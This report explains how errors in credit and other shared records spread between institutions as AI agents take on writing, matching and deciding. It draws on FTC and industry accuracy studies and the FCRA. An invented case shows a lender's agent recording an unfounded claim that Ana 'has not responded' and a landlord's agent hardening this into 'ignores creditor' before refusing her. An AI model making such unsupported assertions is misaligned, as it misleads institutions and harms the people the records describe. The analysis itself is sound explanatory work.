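# Contesting and correcting errors that AI agents pass between institutions

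## Who writes, holds and reads shared records

A shared record is an entry about a person or a firm that one institution writes and other institutions rely on when they make decisions. In a credit file, for example, a bank reports that a customer has missed two payments, and a landlord who has never dealt with that bank turns the customer away. Institutions also share records of insurance claims, tenancies, jobs and bank accounts. Software has handled most of this exchange for decades, but AI agents, meaning systems built on an AI model that take actions with limited human direction, have now begun to write, read and act on these records. A false entry harms someone who did not write it and may never have seen it. That person needs a way to get the entry corrected, and the correction then has to reach every institution that relied on the original.

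US credit reporting is the clearest example of how shared records work. It began in the late 1800s with local lists of people who had not repaid merchants. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it now covers roughly nine in ten US adults.

### The four roles in credit reporting

The record subject is the person or firm that a record is about. The source is whoever first asserts a fact in the record. In US credit law, a furnisher is a lender, debt collector or other body that supplies information to a credit bureau. The bureau is a hub, meaning that it gathers records from many sources and passes them to many users. A user is an institution or AI agent that reads a record to decide something.

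Equifax, Experian and TransUnion are the main hubs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises them, reported in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) that each company held files on more than 200 million adults and received updates on over 1.3 billion accounts a month from about 10,000 furnishers. Furnishing is voluntary. Lenders do it partly because borrowers repay more reliably when missed payments will appear in their files, and partly because the shared data is only useful if everyone contributes. Most furnishers of credit information are therefore also users of it.

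Each month a lender sends the bureau a batch file covering its active accounts. Most lenders use a standard layout called Metro 2, which consists almost entirely of fixed fields: the borrower's name, address, Social Security number and date of birth, the type of account, how late the payments are, and up to 24 months of payment history. Another segment lists other people tied to the account, such as a joint borrower or guarantor, and their relation to it. The bureau's software checks for blank fields and contradictions, such as a new balance on a closed account, but not whether the entries are true. The CFPB found that the bureaus neither ask consumers whether an account is theirs nor inspect the record-keeping of the companies that supply the data.

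The bureau must then decide whose file each account belongs in, and it has no outside register that gives the answer. Its algorithms look for the best match across names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, and they may accept one even when some of these differ. A father and son who share a name and an address can end up with each other's debts in their files, which the industry calls a mixed file. *Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists failed matching and faulty source data among the causes of inaccurate reports. A bureau can fix a bad match by itself, but a false statement from a lender will keep arriving until the lender stops sending it.

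Finally, a bank, insurer, employer or landlord asks for the file, and the bureau can deliver it immediately. Some landlords buy from specialised tenant-screening bureaus. Cooper (2023) notes in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* that specialised reports may add rent payments, arrests and past employment to the credit history.

The bureau often sells a credit score along with the file. A score is a derived record, meaning one computed or inferred from other records, as are summaries and risk labels. Some errors affect derived records more than others. A misspelt maiden name generally doesn't change a score, but on the CFPB's illustrative figures, a single card payment recorded as 30 days late lowers a FICO score of 780 by 90 to 110 points, on a scale of 300 to 850. An error is material when it is large enough to change how institutions treat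 the record subject.

### What the law requires of each role

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, as amended, sets duties for everyone in the chain except the record subject. Furnishers must keep reasonable written policies on accuracy and investigate disputes, which are record subjects' formal claims that a record is wrong or incomplete. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, hubs must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", check who their users are, and make those users certify their purpose. On request, hubs must also show record subjects their files, the sources, and the names of recent recipients, but not risk scores or other predictors. Under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*, a hub that sends an employer damaging public records, such as convictions, must either notify the applicant at the time or maintain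 strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. Users need a permitted purpose. If they refuse someone or charge more because of a report, they must say so, name the hub, disclose any credit score they used, and tell the person about the rights to a free copy and to dispute. In practice, most corrections start when the record subject reads the notice, gets the file and spots the mistake.

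### When AI agents fill the roles

Agents already work near every point of this chain. National Mortgage Professional's *Carrington Deploys AI Agents For Servicing And Collections* (2026) reports that Carrington, a mortgage servicer (a company that collects payments on home loans), is deploying agents to complete customer-service and collections tasks from start to finish. Carrington's vendor reports that the technology is live at eight of the 25 largest US servicers. Among the hubs, TransUnion (2026) has announced an agent for credit analytics, and Experian has opened its risk, identity and decision tools to outside agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued examiners a framework that covers agents in credit decisions, payments and customer service (OCC, 2026).

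One change is that agents write prose, such as case notes and call summaries, as well as coded fields. ICE Mortgage Technology, a software vendor, lists summarising call notes among the uses of AI in servicing. A Metro 2 field for lateness holds a code that anyone with the lender's ledger can check, but a sentence like "borrower seems unwilling to pay" mixes observation with guesswork, and it is hard to say what evidence would refute it.

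Congress faced a human version of this problem in 1970. The privacy group EPIC describes in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)* how investigators for the early credit bureaus gathered gossip from neighbours and sometimes invented damaging material. The statute is therefore stricter about narrative than about payment data. Under the U.S. Code, a bureau may not report adverse information from an interview with a neighbour, friend or associate unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with someone who has independent knowledge, or the person interviewed was the best possible source. It may reuse such information in a later report only if it has verified it again or received it within the previous three months. Because these rules apply to bureaus and to interviews, they probably don't cover a note that an AI agent leaves in a lender's own system.

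Timing changes too. Monthly batch reporting gives a lender some days to notice a mistake before sending it out. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans, is moving servicers to near-real-time reports that follow each event, according to its *FAQs*. Those reports go to Fannie Mae, not to credit bureaus, but they show where servicing systems are heading. Companies that read credit files already received them instantly, and an agent can now add the decision, and whatever follows from it, within seconds. Experian's chief AI officer says in SiliconANGLE's *Experian expands into AI agents with ServiceNow partnership* (2026) that the company keeps people in the loop for regulated decisions. Experian chose that design itself, and none of the user duties above requires other companies to copy it.

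The roles also start to merge. A bank that reports accounts to a credit bureau and buys files from it already holds two of them, though the bureau still sits between the bank and other lenders. The Paypers reports that on Experian's new platform, agents from Experian, its clients and outside partners share a single layer for data access and decision-making. An agent with this access could read a file, infer that an applicant is a poor risk, refuse the loan and save its inference where the next agent will read it. It would then be both a user and a source, and also a hub if it stored other agents' findings and passed them on. So far this is more a capability than a practice, since the platform's early customers mainly use it to manage the risks of their own models.

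A lawsuit over Eightfold's hiring software is a closer example. The software rates job applicants and gives them labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads the application. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that it also compiles data from applicants' social media, location and online activity without offering any way to report mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that they argue applicants should have the same rights to see and correct their information that people have with credit bureaus. If the allegations are right, one system gathers the records, writes new ones and does much of the deciding. In late April 2026 the case was in federal court at the pleading stage, and no court had yet decided whether the FCRA covers such a system.

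### An invented case: Ana and the loan that is not hers

Ana, her former husband Daniel and all the institutions in this case are invented. The couple repaid a joint car loan before they divorced. Daniel later borrows $14,000 from the same lender, in his name alone, and by early May he is 60 days behind. In a chat with the lender's servicing agent, he types that Ana always handled the car payments. The agent searches the lender's system and finds the old joint loan with Ana's name, birth date and Social Security number. It then lists Ana as a joint borrower in a fixed field on the new account and adds a note that reads "Co-borrower Ana responsible for payments, has not responded," although nobody has tried to contact her.

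At the end of May, the lender's batch goes to a credit bureau. Gibbs and colleagues point out that furnishers report a joint account for every borrower on it. The late loan therefore enters Ana's file as well as Daniel's. The identifiers are Ana's, so the bureau matches the record to her correctly. Only the claim that came with them is false, and a search for blank fields or odd balances will not find it.

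On 9 June Ana applies for an apartment. The landlord's screening agent buys her file, sees the loan and queries the lender's servicing agent, which sends back the note. The screening agent writes a summary, "undisclosed delinquent loan, ignores creditor", and refuses the application within a minute. It then saves the summary in a database that two other landlords consult, so it has acted as user, source and hub. Two days later, an agent at Ana's car insurer reads the bureau file at renewal and moves her into a higher price band, a practice some states allow.

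One false assertion has now produced five records: the lender's field, the lender's note, the bureau's entry, the landlord's summary and the insurer's price band. Finding them all requires the provenance of each one, meaning who asserted it, on what evidence, from which earlier records, and who received it. Recall is the process of getting a correction to every holder of the false record and of the records derived from it. Even if the bureau deletes its entry, the lender's next monthly batch can put the loan back unless the lender also corrects its own field. Credit law calls this reinsertion.

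### Four things Ana might ask for

Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a record or decision, have it examined and have it changed. Discussions of it often treat several requests as one, even though they go to different institutions and each can fail separately.

Ana can contest the record by telling the bureau and the lender that she never signed for the loan. The CFPB's consumer guidance, *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, recommends contacting both. If she wins this factual dispute, the loan comes off her file, but the landlord's refusal still stands.

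To change the refusal, Ana has to contest the decision with the landlord. She learns from the FCRA notice that she may obtain her file and dispute it with the bureau, but the notice gives her no right to have the landlord reconsider her application. Job applicants are somewhat better off because an employer must give them the report before acting on it, but EPIC warns that people who discover an error after a rejection may not be able to correct it before the job is gone. People can also have good reason to challenge a decision based on an accurate record. If the loan had really been hers, Ana might still object to a rule against accepting anyone who is 60 days late on any payment.

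The bureau cannot tell Ana why the landlord refused her, and the U.S. Code requires the landlord's notice to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The notice does lead her to the bureau's file, where she will find the loan but not the servicing agent's note, which went straight from one agent to another. When a lender refuses credit because of information from someone other than a bureau, the applicant may ask in writing what the information was about, but that provision does not cover apartments. Even a full explanation would not correct the error, because "Refused because of a late joint loan" could accurately describe a decision that rested on a false record.

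Correcting the record does not automatically compensate Ana for what the error cost her, such as a more expensive apartment or months of higher premiums. Since Congress amended the FCRA in 1996, consumers have been able to sue furnishers, but only after the furnisher has had a chance to reinvestigate and fix the mistake. If Ana sues the lender without first disputing the record, she may lose a claim she could otherwise have won.

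## How often credit records are wrong

Published error rates for US credit reports run from 0.24% to 79%, largely because researchers counted different things. Both extremes appear in *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. The low figure comes from a 1992 study commissioned by the credit bureaus' trade association. Among people whom lenders had refused credit, 8% asked to see their report, and 3% of those got the refusal reversed, or 0.24% of everyone refused. This method treated the reports of people who never looked as error-free. The high figure comes from a 2004 survey by the campaign group U.S. PIRG, which asked people to read their own reports and counted every mistake, however trivial.

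### What counts as an error

A suspected error is an entry that someone, usually the record subject, believes is wrong. It becomes a disputed error when the record subject files a dispute. If the bureau then alters or deletes the entry, the result is a changed record, which is good but imperfect evidence that the entry was false. A material error is one large enough to change how institutions treat the record subject, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dividing the number of each by the number of people or reports examined gives a different rate, but all of these rates are called the "error rate".

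Ana's loan is a material error by the time the landlord reads her file. It becomes a suspected error only when she sees the file herself, and whether the bureau ever changes the record depends partly on what the lender tells it.

The FTC uses "material" more loosely, for any error in the kind of information used to calculate a credit score, even if correcting it doesn't change the score. "Score-relevant" is a clearer name for these errors.

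### The FTC's 2012 study

In 2003, Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. After two pilots, the agency drew a random sample of about 200,000 people from the three national bureaus' databases and invited 28,549 of them to take part. It invited proportionally more people with low credit scores, and paid them more, because they were less likely to reply. Of those whose invitations could be delivered, 3.9% took part. This gave the study 1,001 usable participants with 2,968 reports.

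A trained researcher went through the reports with each participant by phone. This cleared up some false alarms, such as an unfamiliar company name on a familiar debt. If a possible error that could affect the credit score remained, the researcher drafted dispute letters for the participant to sign and post. Analysts at FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, recalculated the score as if every alleged error were real. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. If a bureau had made only some of the requested changes, FICO scored the report again, using a frozen copy of the original so that ordinary events like a new card balance could not affect the comparison.

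| What the FTC counted | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes over a possible score-relevant error | 262 (26.2%) | 572 (19.3%) |
| At least one disputed item changed | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score rose into a better car-loan tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

About one person in four found a possible error, one in five had something corrected, and one in twenty had an error that could have worsened the terms of a loan. For more than half of the 129 people whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points. The FTC did not observe lending decisions, but it used FICO's tiers for car loans to judge which changes would matter, because a one-point change can move someone into a different tier while a 25-point change within a tier may have no effect.

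About four in five of the 262 people who disputed items saw some change, but only 97 had every disputed item settled. For 109 others, some disputes succeeded and some failed, and the remaining 56 got no change. The bureaus changed 395 of 708 disputed account entries and 267 of 502 disputed collections entries, a little over half in each case.

It is also unclear how many of the changed entries were false. The FTC's Maneesha Mithal told a Senate subcommittee that the study treated any change to a report as confirming the alleged error. But a bureau must also delete or change an entry if the furnisher doesn't verify it in time, and some furnishers accept whatever the consumer says, so some participants may have had true information removed. On the other hand, if every alleged error had been real, the scores on 363 reports would have changed instead of 211.

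The low response rate is a weakness, and the FTC checked whether it had biased the results. After weighting, participants and people who ignored the invitation had almost identical average credit scores. But participants had more than twice as many accounts already under dispute, which suggests that people with a grievance were more likely to join. That would push the measured error rate up. Participants were also younger and better educated than the general population, and those groups had fewer confirmed errors in the study, which would push the rate down. The FTC expected the overall bias to be modest. Even without any bias, the 5.2% estimate has a range of about 3.8% to 6.6% if participants are treated as a simple random sample.

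### From reports to people

The same tier-changing errors affected 2.2% of reports and 5.2% of people. Affected people had an average of 1.25 affected reports each, so the 65 affected reports belonged to 52 people, or 5.2% of the 1,001 people.

Without that average, the per-report rate gives only a range for the per-person rate. If errors fell on reports independently, a rate of *p* per report would give 1 − (1 − *p*)³ for a person with three reports, or 6.4% when *p* is 2.2%. If the same people had the error on all three reports, the per-person rate would stay at 2.2%. The true figure is close to the independent case, and at least 39 of the 52 people had only one report that crossed a tier, so whether they were charged more might have depended on which report the lender bought. Disputes cluster much more on the same people's reports. If disputes were independent, 47% of people would have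 had at least one disputed report, but only 26% did, because people who found a problem on one report usually found it on another too.

How much an error matters also depends on how the lender combines the reports. In *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (2013), Turner, Varghese and colleagues calculate from the FTC's data that 4.1% of people had a change of 30 points or more on at least one report, but only 1.6% had an average change that large across all three.

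They also point out that a hub can have a higher error rate than any of its sources. Suppose ten sources each hold a false record on 1% of people, and their mistakes are independent. Then 9.6% of people (1 − 0.99¹⁰) have at least one error in the combined file. Adding sources raises that figure even if no source becomes less accurate, so a rising per-person rate may only mean that files draw on more sources.

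The denominators in these figures are easy to confuse. Turner and colleagues warn against confusing reports with people, yet their abstract gives the 2.2% of reports as a share of participants. Arnold & Porter's *FTC FACTA Report* (2013), a law firm's summary, describes the 206 people who saw a change as one in five of those who disputed, but they were one in five of all participants and four in five of those who disputed.

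### The industry-funded study

Turner and colleagues work for the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), which published its own accuracy study in 2011. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the credit bureaus' trade body, paid for the study, although it describes the study as independent. PERC recruited 2,338 people from a market-research panel, matching the census on age, income, race and other traits, but not on credit score. Participants examined 3,876 reports in total, and most participants looked at only one. They used a guidebook instead of getting help from an expert by phone.

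In PERC's study, 0.5% of reports moved to a better credit tier after a dispute, compared with 2.2% in the FTC study. PERC's participants had no help with their disputes, which probably explains part of the gap. They saw a possible inaccuracy in about 19% of reports but disputed only about 13%, despite reminders and extra incentives. Turner and colleagues estimate that if the people who held back had disputed as successfully as those who did, about 1.2% of reports would have moved to a better tier. The share of reports with any score increase would have risen from 3.1% to 6.4%, almost the same as the FTC's 6.6%. These estimates may be too high, since people may have chosen not to dispute their weakest complaints. The studies also used different scores and tiers, so some of the remaining gap may not reflect a difference in accuracy.

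The FTC's figure is the better estimate of how often credit files contain errors, because the study's participants had expert help and its sample matched the national distribution of credit scores. PERC's results are closer to what people find when they check their own files without help. In both studies, errors that moved someone to a different credit tier were a small fraction of the errors people suspected.

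### The Consumer Reports surveys

Surveys that count the errors people report, without confirming them, give higher numbers. Consumer Reports (2021), a consumer organisation, asked volunteers to check their credit reports and fill in a short questionnaire. Of the 5,858 who did, just over a third reported at least one error, and about one in ten reported an error in their financial data. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) repeated the survey with 4,308 volunteers. Among the roughly 3,250 who managed to open a report, 44% said they found an error, including 34% who reported one in their personal information and 27% who reported one about a debt. Some reported both kinds.

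The rise in debt errors from about 10% to 27% is weak evidence that reports got worse. Consumer Reports worked on the 2024 survey with WorkMoney, a group that helps people cut their costs. WorkMoney recruited its members for the survey by text message, and about 35% of respondents had household incomes under $20,000. Neither survey used a random sample, and nobody checked whether the suspected errors were real.

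Consumer Reports also ran nationally representative surveys, in which 12% of people who had ever checked their credit report said in January 2021 that they had found an error, and 11% said so in October 2023. Those figures are probably too low, because respondents had to remember what they had noticed, perhaps years earlier, whereas the volunteers had just checked their reports with instructions on what to look for.

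In *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (June 2026), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the Consumer Reports percentages as similar to the FTC's. The closest match is between the 27% who suspected a debt error in 2024 and the 26% in the FTC study who disputed an error relevant to their credit score. The FTC's one-in-five figure is a different measure because it counts only people whose reports the bureaus changed.

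### Errors that these studies miss

Each of these methods starts with a person reading a report and objecting to something in it, but many people never read one. Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* found that only 25% of the 4,193 people in a representative British survey had checked their credit report in the previous five years. Of those, 32% found a mistake, or about 8% of the public. The error rate among the other 75% is unknown.

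A quarter of the 2024 Consumer Reports volunteers tried to open their credit reports and could not. One said that Experian had tested her identity with questions about her ex-husband and his wife. When a file mixes two people's records, such questions can lock out the person best able to notice the error, and a survey of people who opened their reports will miss it. People who do read their reports also overlook errors. Turner and colleagues suggest planting false entries in reports and counting how many of them readers catch, which neither study did.

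Errors that favour the person a record describes also mostly go undetected. If the lender's agent had put the late loan in Ana's name alone, Daniel's file would look better than it should, and he would have little reason to complain. Participants in the FTC study mainly disputed negative information, and the agency says it cannot estimate how common favourable errors are, though corrections lowered the score on 16 reports.

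A false record can also survive a dispute because its source confirms it. If Ana's lender checks her complaint against the field that its agent filled in, it will find her name there and tell the bureau that the loan is hers. She would then count among the 26% in the FTC's figures who disputed, but not among the 21% with a confirmed error. The FTC acknowledged that people in this position may still have inaccurate reports.

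The FTC later surveyed 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Their continued belief doesn't prove them right, but it makes it hard to treat every unchanged record as accurate. Among people whose reports had changed, the FTC found only two cases of deleted negative information returning, or about 1%.

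The FTC's study is still the best national measurement, but it is now 14 years old. The bureaus have since stopped listing paid medical debts and unpaid ones under $500, which should have removed some faulty collections entries. Complaints about errors have multiplied over the same period, but an error rate can't be calculated from them without a count of the files examined. The rate today could be higher or lower than in 2012.

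### Auditing records that AI agents write

An audit of agent-written records could borrow much of the FTC's method, but it would need to count more things. Ana's case involves one affected person and one original false assertion, but five records and two decisions. If she were the only victim among 100 people with 20 records each, the error rate would be 1% of people and 0.25% of records. Auditors would need to report people, original assertions, records and decisions separately, and trace each false record back to the assertion it came from. Otherwise they could not tell whether a network had copied one mistake widely or made many separate mistakes.

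The sample would have to come from the records themselves, including notes and summaries that the people they describe never see. Auditors would compare each assertion with evidence from outside the system that produced it, such as a signed contract or a recording of the call. They would look as hard for errors that help people as for errors that hurt them. They would also need a category for assertions that no evidence could settle, such as "borrower seems unwilling to pay".

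Planting false entries in test files would show what share of errors the auditors miss. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, then finding 30 real errors suggests there are about 50, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

To find out which errors are material, auditors could adapt FICO's rescoring. They would replace the false record with a true one, keep everything else the agent read the same, and run the decision again. Because an agent built on a language model, unlike a scoring formula, may give different answers to the same input, auditors would have to run both versions many times. If the landlord's agent refused Ana in 90 of 100 runs with the false loan in her file and in 15 of 100 without it, the error would be material, even though a single pair of runs might have ended in two refusals.

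## How one error reaches many institutions

By mid-June, the false claim that Ana shares Daniel's loan is in the systems of her lender, a credit bureau, a landlord and an insurer. The lender's agent made the original mistake, and the other institutions either repeated it or drew conclusions from it. Errors spread through shared records in five ways: copying, false matching, derivation, resale and feedback. Most real cases combine several.

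### Copying

A lender that reports to all three national bureaus sends each of them the same data, so one wrong field produces three wrong files. Those files can later come to differ from one another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) describes consumers who tried to correct inaccurate information and got a different outcome at each bureau.

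AI agents often reword what they copy. The servicing agent's note said that Ana "has not responded", and the landlord's agent changed this to "ignores creditor". A bureau can find copies of a fixed field by comparing values, but a search for the lender's sentence would miss the landlord's summary. The new wording is also harsher. Someone may not have responded because nobody contacted her, but "ignores" implies that somebody did.

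### False matching

Copying put a false claim about Ana in her file, but a file can also be wrong because false matching adds a true claim about somebody else. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the bureaus accept a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number, which can mix two people's files.

Bureaus have a reason to tolerate a wrong digit in a Social Security number. A check digit, calculated from a number's other digits, lets a computer spot most typing errors. Social Security numbers have none, and people usually type them by hand, so mistakes get through at the point of entry, as the National Academies' *State Voter Registration Databases* explains. If a bureau required all nine digits to match, a record with one typing error might never reach the right file. A looser rule gets that record to the right file but also lets in some that belong to other people.

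For any nine-digit number, 81 others differ from it in one digit and 2,916 differ in two, so 2,997 wrong numbers would pass a test that requires only seven digits to match. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) reports that the agency has nearly 390 million records, out of a billion possible combinations. If the issued numbers were spread evenly, about 1,170 of them would pass as Ana's. Most of those people have nothing else in common with her, and the bureaus also compare names, addresses and birth dates. The risk is greatest for people whose other details are similar, such as relatives at one address. The same people are likely to be mismatched repeatedly, because next month's data goes through the same matching rule.

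Some companies have used even looser rules. The National Consumer Law Center (2021) found that LexisNexis needed only a matching first and last name to list a property as someone's in its Accurint reports, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) used to decide who qualified for benefits. A claimant could therefore appear to own a house that belonged to someone else with the same name.

A match on all nine digits can still be wrong if somebody else is using the number. Justice in Aging and the National Consumer Law Center (2024) describe a lawsuit by Vanessa Muniz Gerena, a Virginia homemaker who received food benefits. She alleges that the state obtained a report from The Work Number, Equifax's payroll database, which listed her as a full-time worker at a plant in Alabama. She had not worked for any company since 2015. Her file also listed jobs at Walmart and Amazon, with addresses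 in two Florida towns. The two groups present this as a case of identity theft. If they are right, the payroll entries may accurately describe someone else's work, and only the link to Muniz Gerena is false.

Agents that exchange prose could make it harder to match records to the right person. The landlord's summary, "undisclosed delinquent loan, ignores creditor", contains no birth date or Social Security number. If the database stores it under Ana's name alone, another landlord's agent could attach it to a different woman with the same name.

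### Derivation

A false debt lowers a credit score, and the low score leads a lender to refuse a loan, even when the scoring formula and the lender's cut-off both work as intended. Many credit histories produce the same score, so nobody can identify the false debt from the score alone.

A wrong label can do as much damage as a wrong amount. Justice in Aging and the National Consumer Law Center quote a benefits recipient whose Work Number file listed thousands of dollars of travel reimbursements as overtime. Social Security doesn't count travel reimbursements as income, but the agency wrote to the recipient claiming it had overpaid $5,500 in benefits. Equifax replied that it only reports what employers supply. The employer did not know how the payments had become overtime. Checking the amounts would not have revealed the mistake, because they were listed in the wrong column.

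Agents produce derived records that are harder to redo than a credit score. FICO could rescore the reports in the FTC's accuracy study because it had a fixed formula and a frozen copy of each report. If an agent reads a credit file, a note and an application, then writes "high-risk tenant", nobody can repeat the judgement with the error removed unless the landlord has kept all three inputs.

### Resale

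When a lender sells an unpaid debt, the buyer receives a file of account data and can begin reporting the debt under its own name. A debt may be sold several times, and information can be lost in each sale, so a buyer may not have the original application or the last statement. The Metro 2 format has a field for the original creditor, but if a buyer leaves it blank, a bureau may list the same debt twice.

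Suppose Ana's lender sells Daniel's loan in August. The sale file names Ana as a joint borrower and includes the servicing agent's note. If Ana later persuades the lender that she never signed, the lender can correct its own ledger, but the buyer will keep reporting from the file it bought.

Companies also resell the records themselves. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) describes "tri-merge" companies, which combine the three bureaus' files into one report for mortgage lenders. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, may buy or license it from the companies that collected it. People can't correct a broker's file if they don't know it exists.

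A similar handover happens when a business changes software vendors and gives a new agent the old one's notes. If the notes don't include their sources, the new agent can't tell a note based on a signed contract from one based on Daniel's chat message.

### Feedback

Being refused by one lender can hurt a person's chances with others. When someone applies for credit, the lender's request for their file usually leaves an entry called a hard inquiry. Gibbs and colleagues explain that other lenders can see these inquiries, which lower the applicant's score. If a lender refuses Ana because of the false loan, she will probably try other lenders, and each application can make the next one less likely to succeed. Several inquiries with no new account may also suggest that lenders refused her, even though the inquiries don't record refusals.

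Lenders have a sensible reason to worry about earlier refusals. Gibbs and colleagues summarise a 1998 model by Shaffer in which a lender who approves a previously rejected applicant faces a "winner's curse", because the lenders who said no may have known something important. That reasoning is sound if the earlier lenders used different information, but if they all read the same false record, the second and third refusals add no evidence about the applicant.

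A false record can also lead to accurate ones. Ana's higher insurance premium might leave her short of money and cause her to miss a credit card payment. The record of the missed payment would be accurate, and it would stay in her file after the bureau deleted the loan.

Credit files omit refusals, but agents can easily store them. If the landlord's agent saves "application refused, 9 June" in the shared database, two other landlords' agents may count the refusal against her and add their own refusals. The database would then contain three refusals, all resulting from one message from Daniel.

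### How errors add up across sources

Suppose each of *n* sources is wrong about a given person with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. All of them are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error rate of each source | 3 sources | 10 sources | 30 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
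| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

An agent that can query 100 sources, each 99% accurate, will more often than not have at least one false record within reach.

The formula fails when sources share a cause of error. If ten sources each have a 1% error rate and their mistakes are independent, 9.6% of people have at least one false record, but only about 0.4% have two or more, so almost everyone affected can point to nine correct records. If all ten take their data from one supplier with the same error rate, only 1% of people are affected, but each of them has ten false records.

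If the ten sources make independent mistakes and each then copies all the others' false entries without checking them, 9.6% of people end up with an error in all ten sources. The number of false records per 100 people rises from 10 to about 96, even though no source makes more mistakes of its own.

Sources that share software can also make the same mistakes. If eight of the ten sources use the same agent, and it makes the same mistakes about the same people at all eight, they act as one source. That leaves three independent sources and lowers the chance of at least one error to 3.0%. This assumption is extreme, because two companies using the same product usually have different documents about a person. But Carrington's vendor already supplies several large mortgage servicers, so a flaw in its software could affect many borrowers at once.

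### How one report can look like three

Sharing also makes an error look better supported than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are committing fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. One type of fraud report appears for 50% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest applicants, so it is ten times as common among fraudsters (a likelihood ratio of 10).

Fifty fraudsters and 495 honest people will have such a report, so the chance that a reported person is a fraudster is 50 out of 545, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99.

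Suppose three institutions hold a report on the same applicant. If each investigated separately, a user can multiply the odds of fraud by 10 three times. The odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if one institution investigated and the other two repeated its report, the probability is still 9%. The same 545 people now have three reports each, and 495 of them are honest, but a user who treats the reports as independent will expect only about 49 to be. Treating even one repetition as new evidence would raise the estimated probability of fraud to about 50%.

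A second institution that passes on a report adds evidence only if it is less likely to pass on false reports than true ones. Suppose it checks what it receives, passes on every true report and rejects half of the false ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability of fraud rises from 9% to about 17%. Treating its agreement as a separate investigation would wrongly raise the probability to 50%.

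The landlord's agent makes this mistake if it treats the servicing agent's note as confirmation of the bureau's entry. Both came from the same lender's agent, which would have maintained its claim whether or not Ana had signed. A reader of a tri-merge report can make the same mistake when one lender has sent a false account to all three bureaus.

Official accuracy checks can have this weakness too. SSA supported its plan to use The Work Number with a study that found it 95.6% accurate. Justice in Aging and the National Consumer Law Center object that the study compared payroll data with pay stubs. Both normally come from the employer, so if the employer had also labelled travel payments as overtime on the stub, the records would have matched despite the error. SSA acknowledged that the study also could not detect wages reported for someone who wasn't working.

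### Rumours in sensor networks

This problem is well known in data fusion, which combines estimates from many sensors. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes "rumor propagation" or "double counting", in which data that a sensor sent earlier comes back to it. If the sensor treats the data as new, the confidence assigned to its estimate rises without any new information. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) warns that this eventually spreads overconfident and incorrect beliefs across the network.

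Networks with loops are especially vulnerable, according to *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015). Ana's case would contain a loop if her lender's agent consulted the landlords' database. The agent would find "ignores creditor" there and might mistake its own note for independent confirmation.

The exact solution is to remove the information the sources share. If two institutions hold the same fraud report, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, a user multiplies the ratios and divides by the shared 10, which leaves 10. To do this, the user must know what the institutions share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion* says that each participant has to track the provenance of every piece of information it sends or receives. This is fairly simple when the network has no loops or when every participant is linked directly to every other. In general, though, tracking and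 removing shared information takes heavy computation, as *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes.

When the pedigree is missing, engineers often use covariance intersection, a cautious method that takes a weighted average of the estimates instead of adding up their evidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents a version for networks with no central hub, where the sources' independence is doubtful. For the fraud reports, one could similarly give each a third of its usual weight. Three likelihood ratios of 10 then combine to 10, and the estimate stays at 9%.

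That estimate is right if two of the institutions copied the third, but far too low if all three investigated separately, because the evidence then supports 91%. *On the Consistency and Confidence of Distributed Dynamic State Estimation* (2015) finds that the method is most likely to be too conservative when the sources are only weakly related. An agent that doesn't know where reports came from therefore has to risk either condemning honest people on repeated rumours or ignoring genuine corroboration.

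The comparison with sensors has limits. Engineers can test a radar and measure its typical error, but nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a sentence like "borrower seems unwilling to pay". Provenance would show whether three such sentences came from three observations or one, but it would not supply that ratio.

### Living people in US death records

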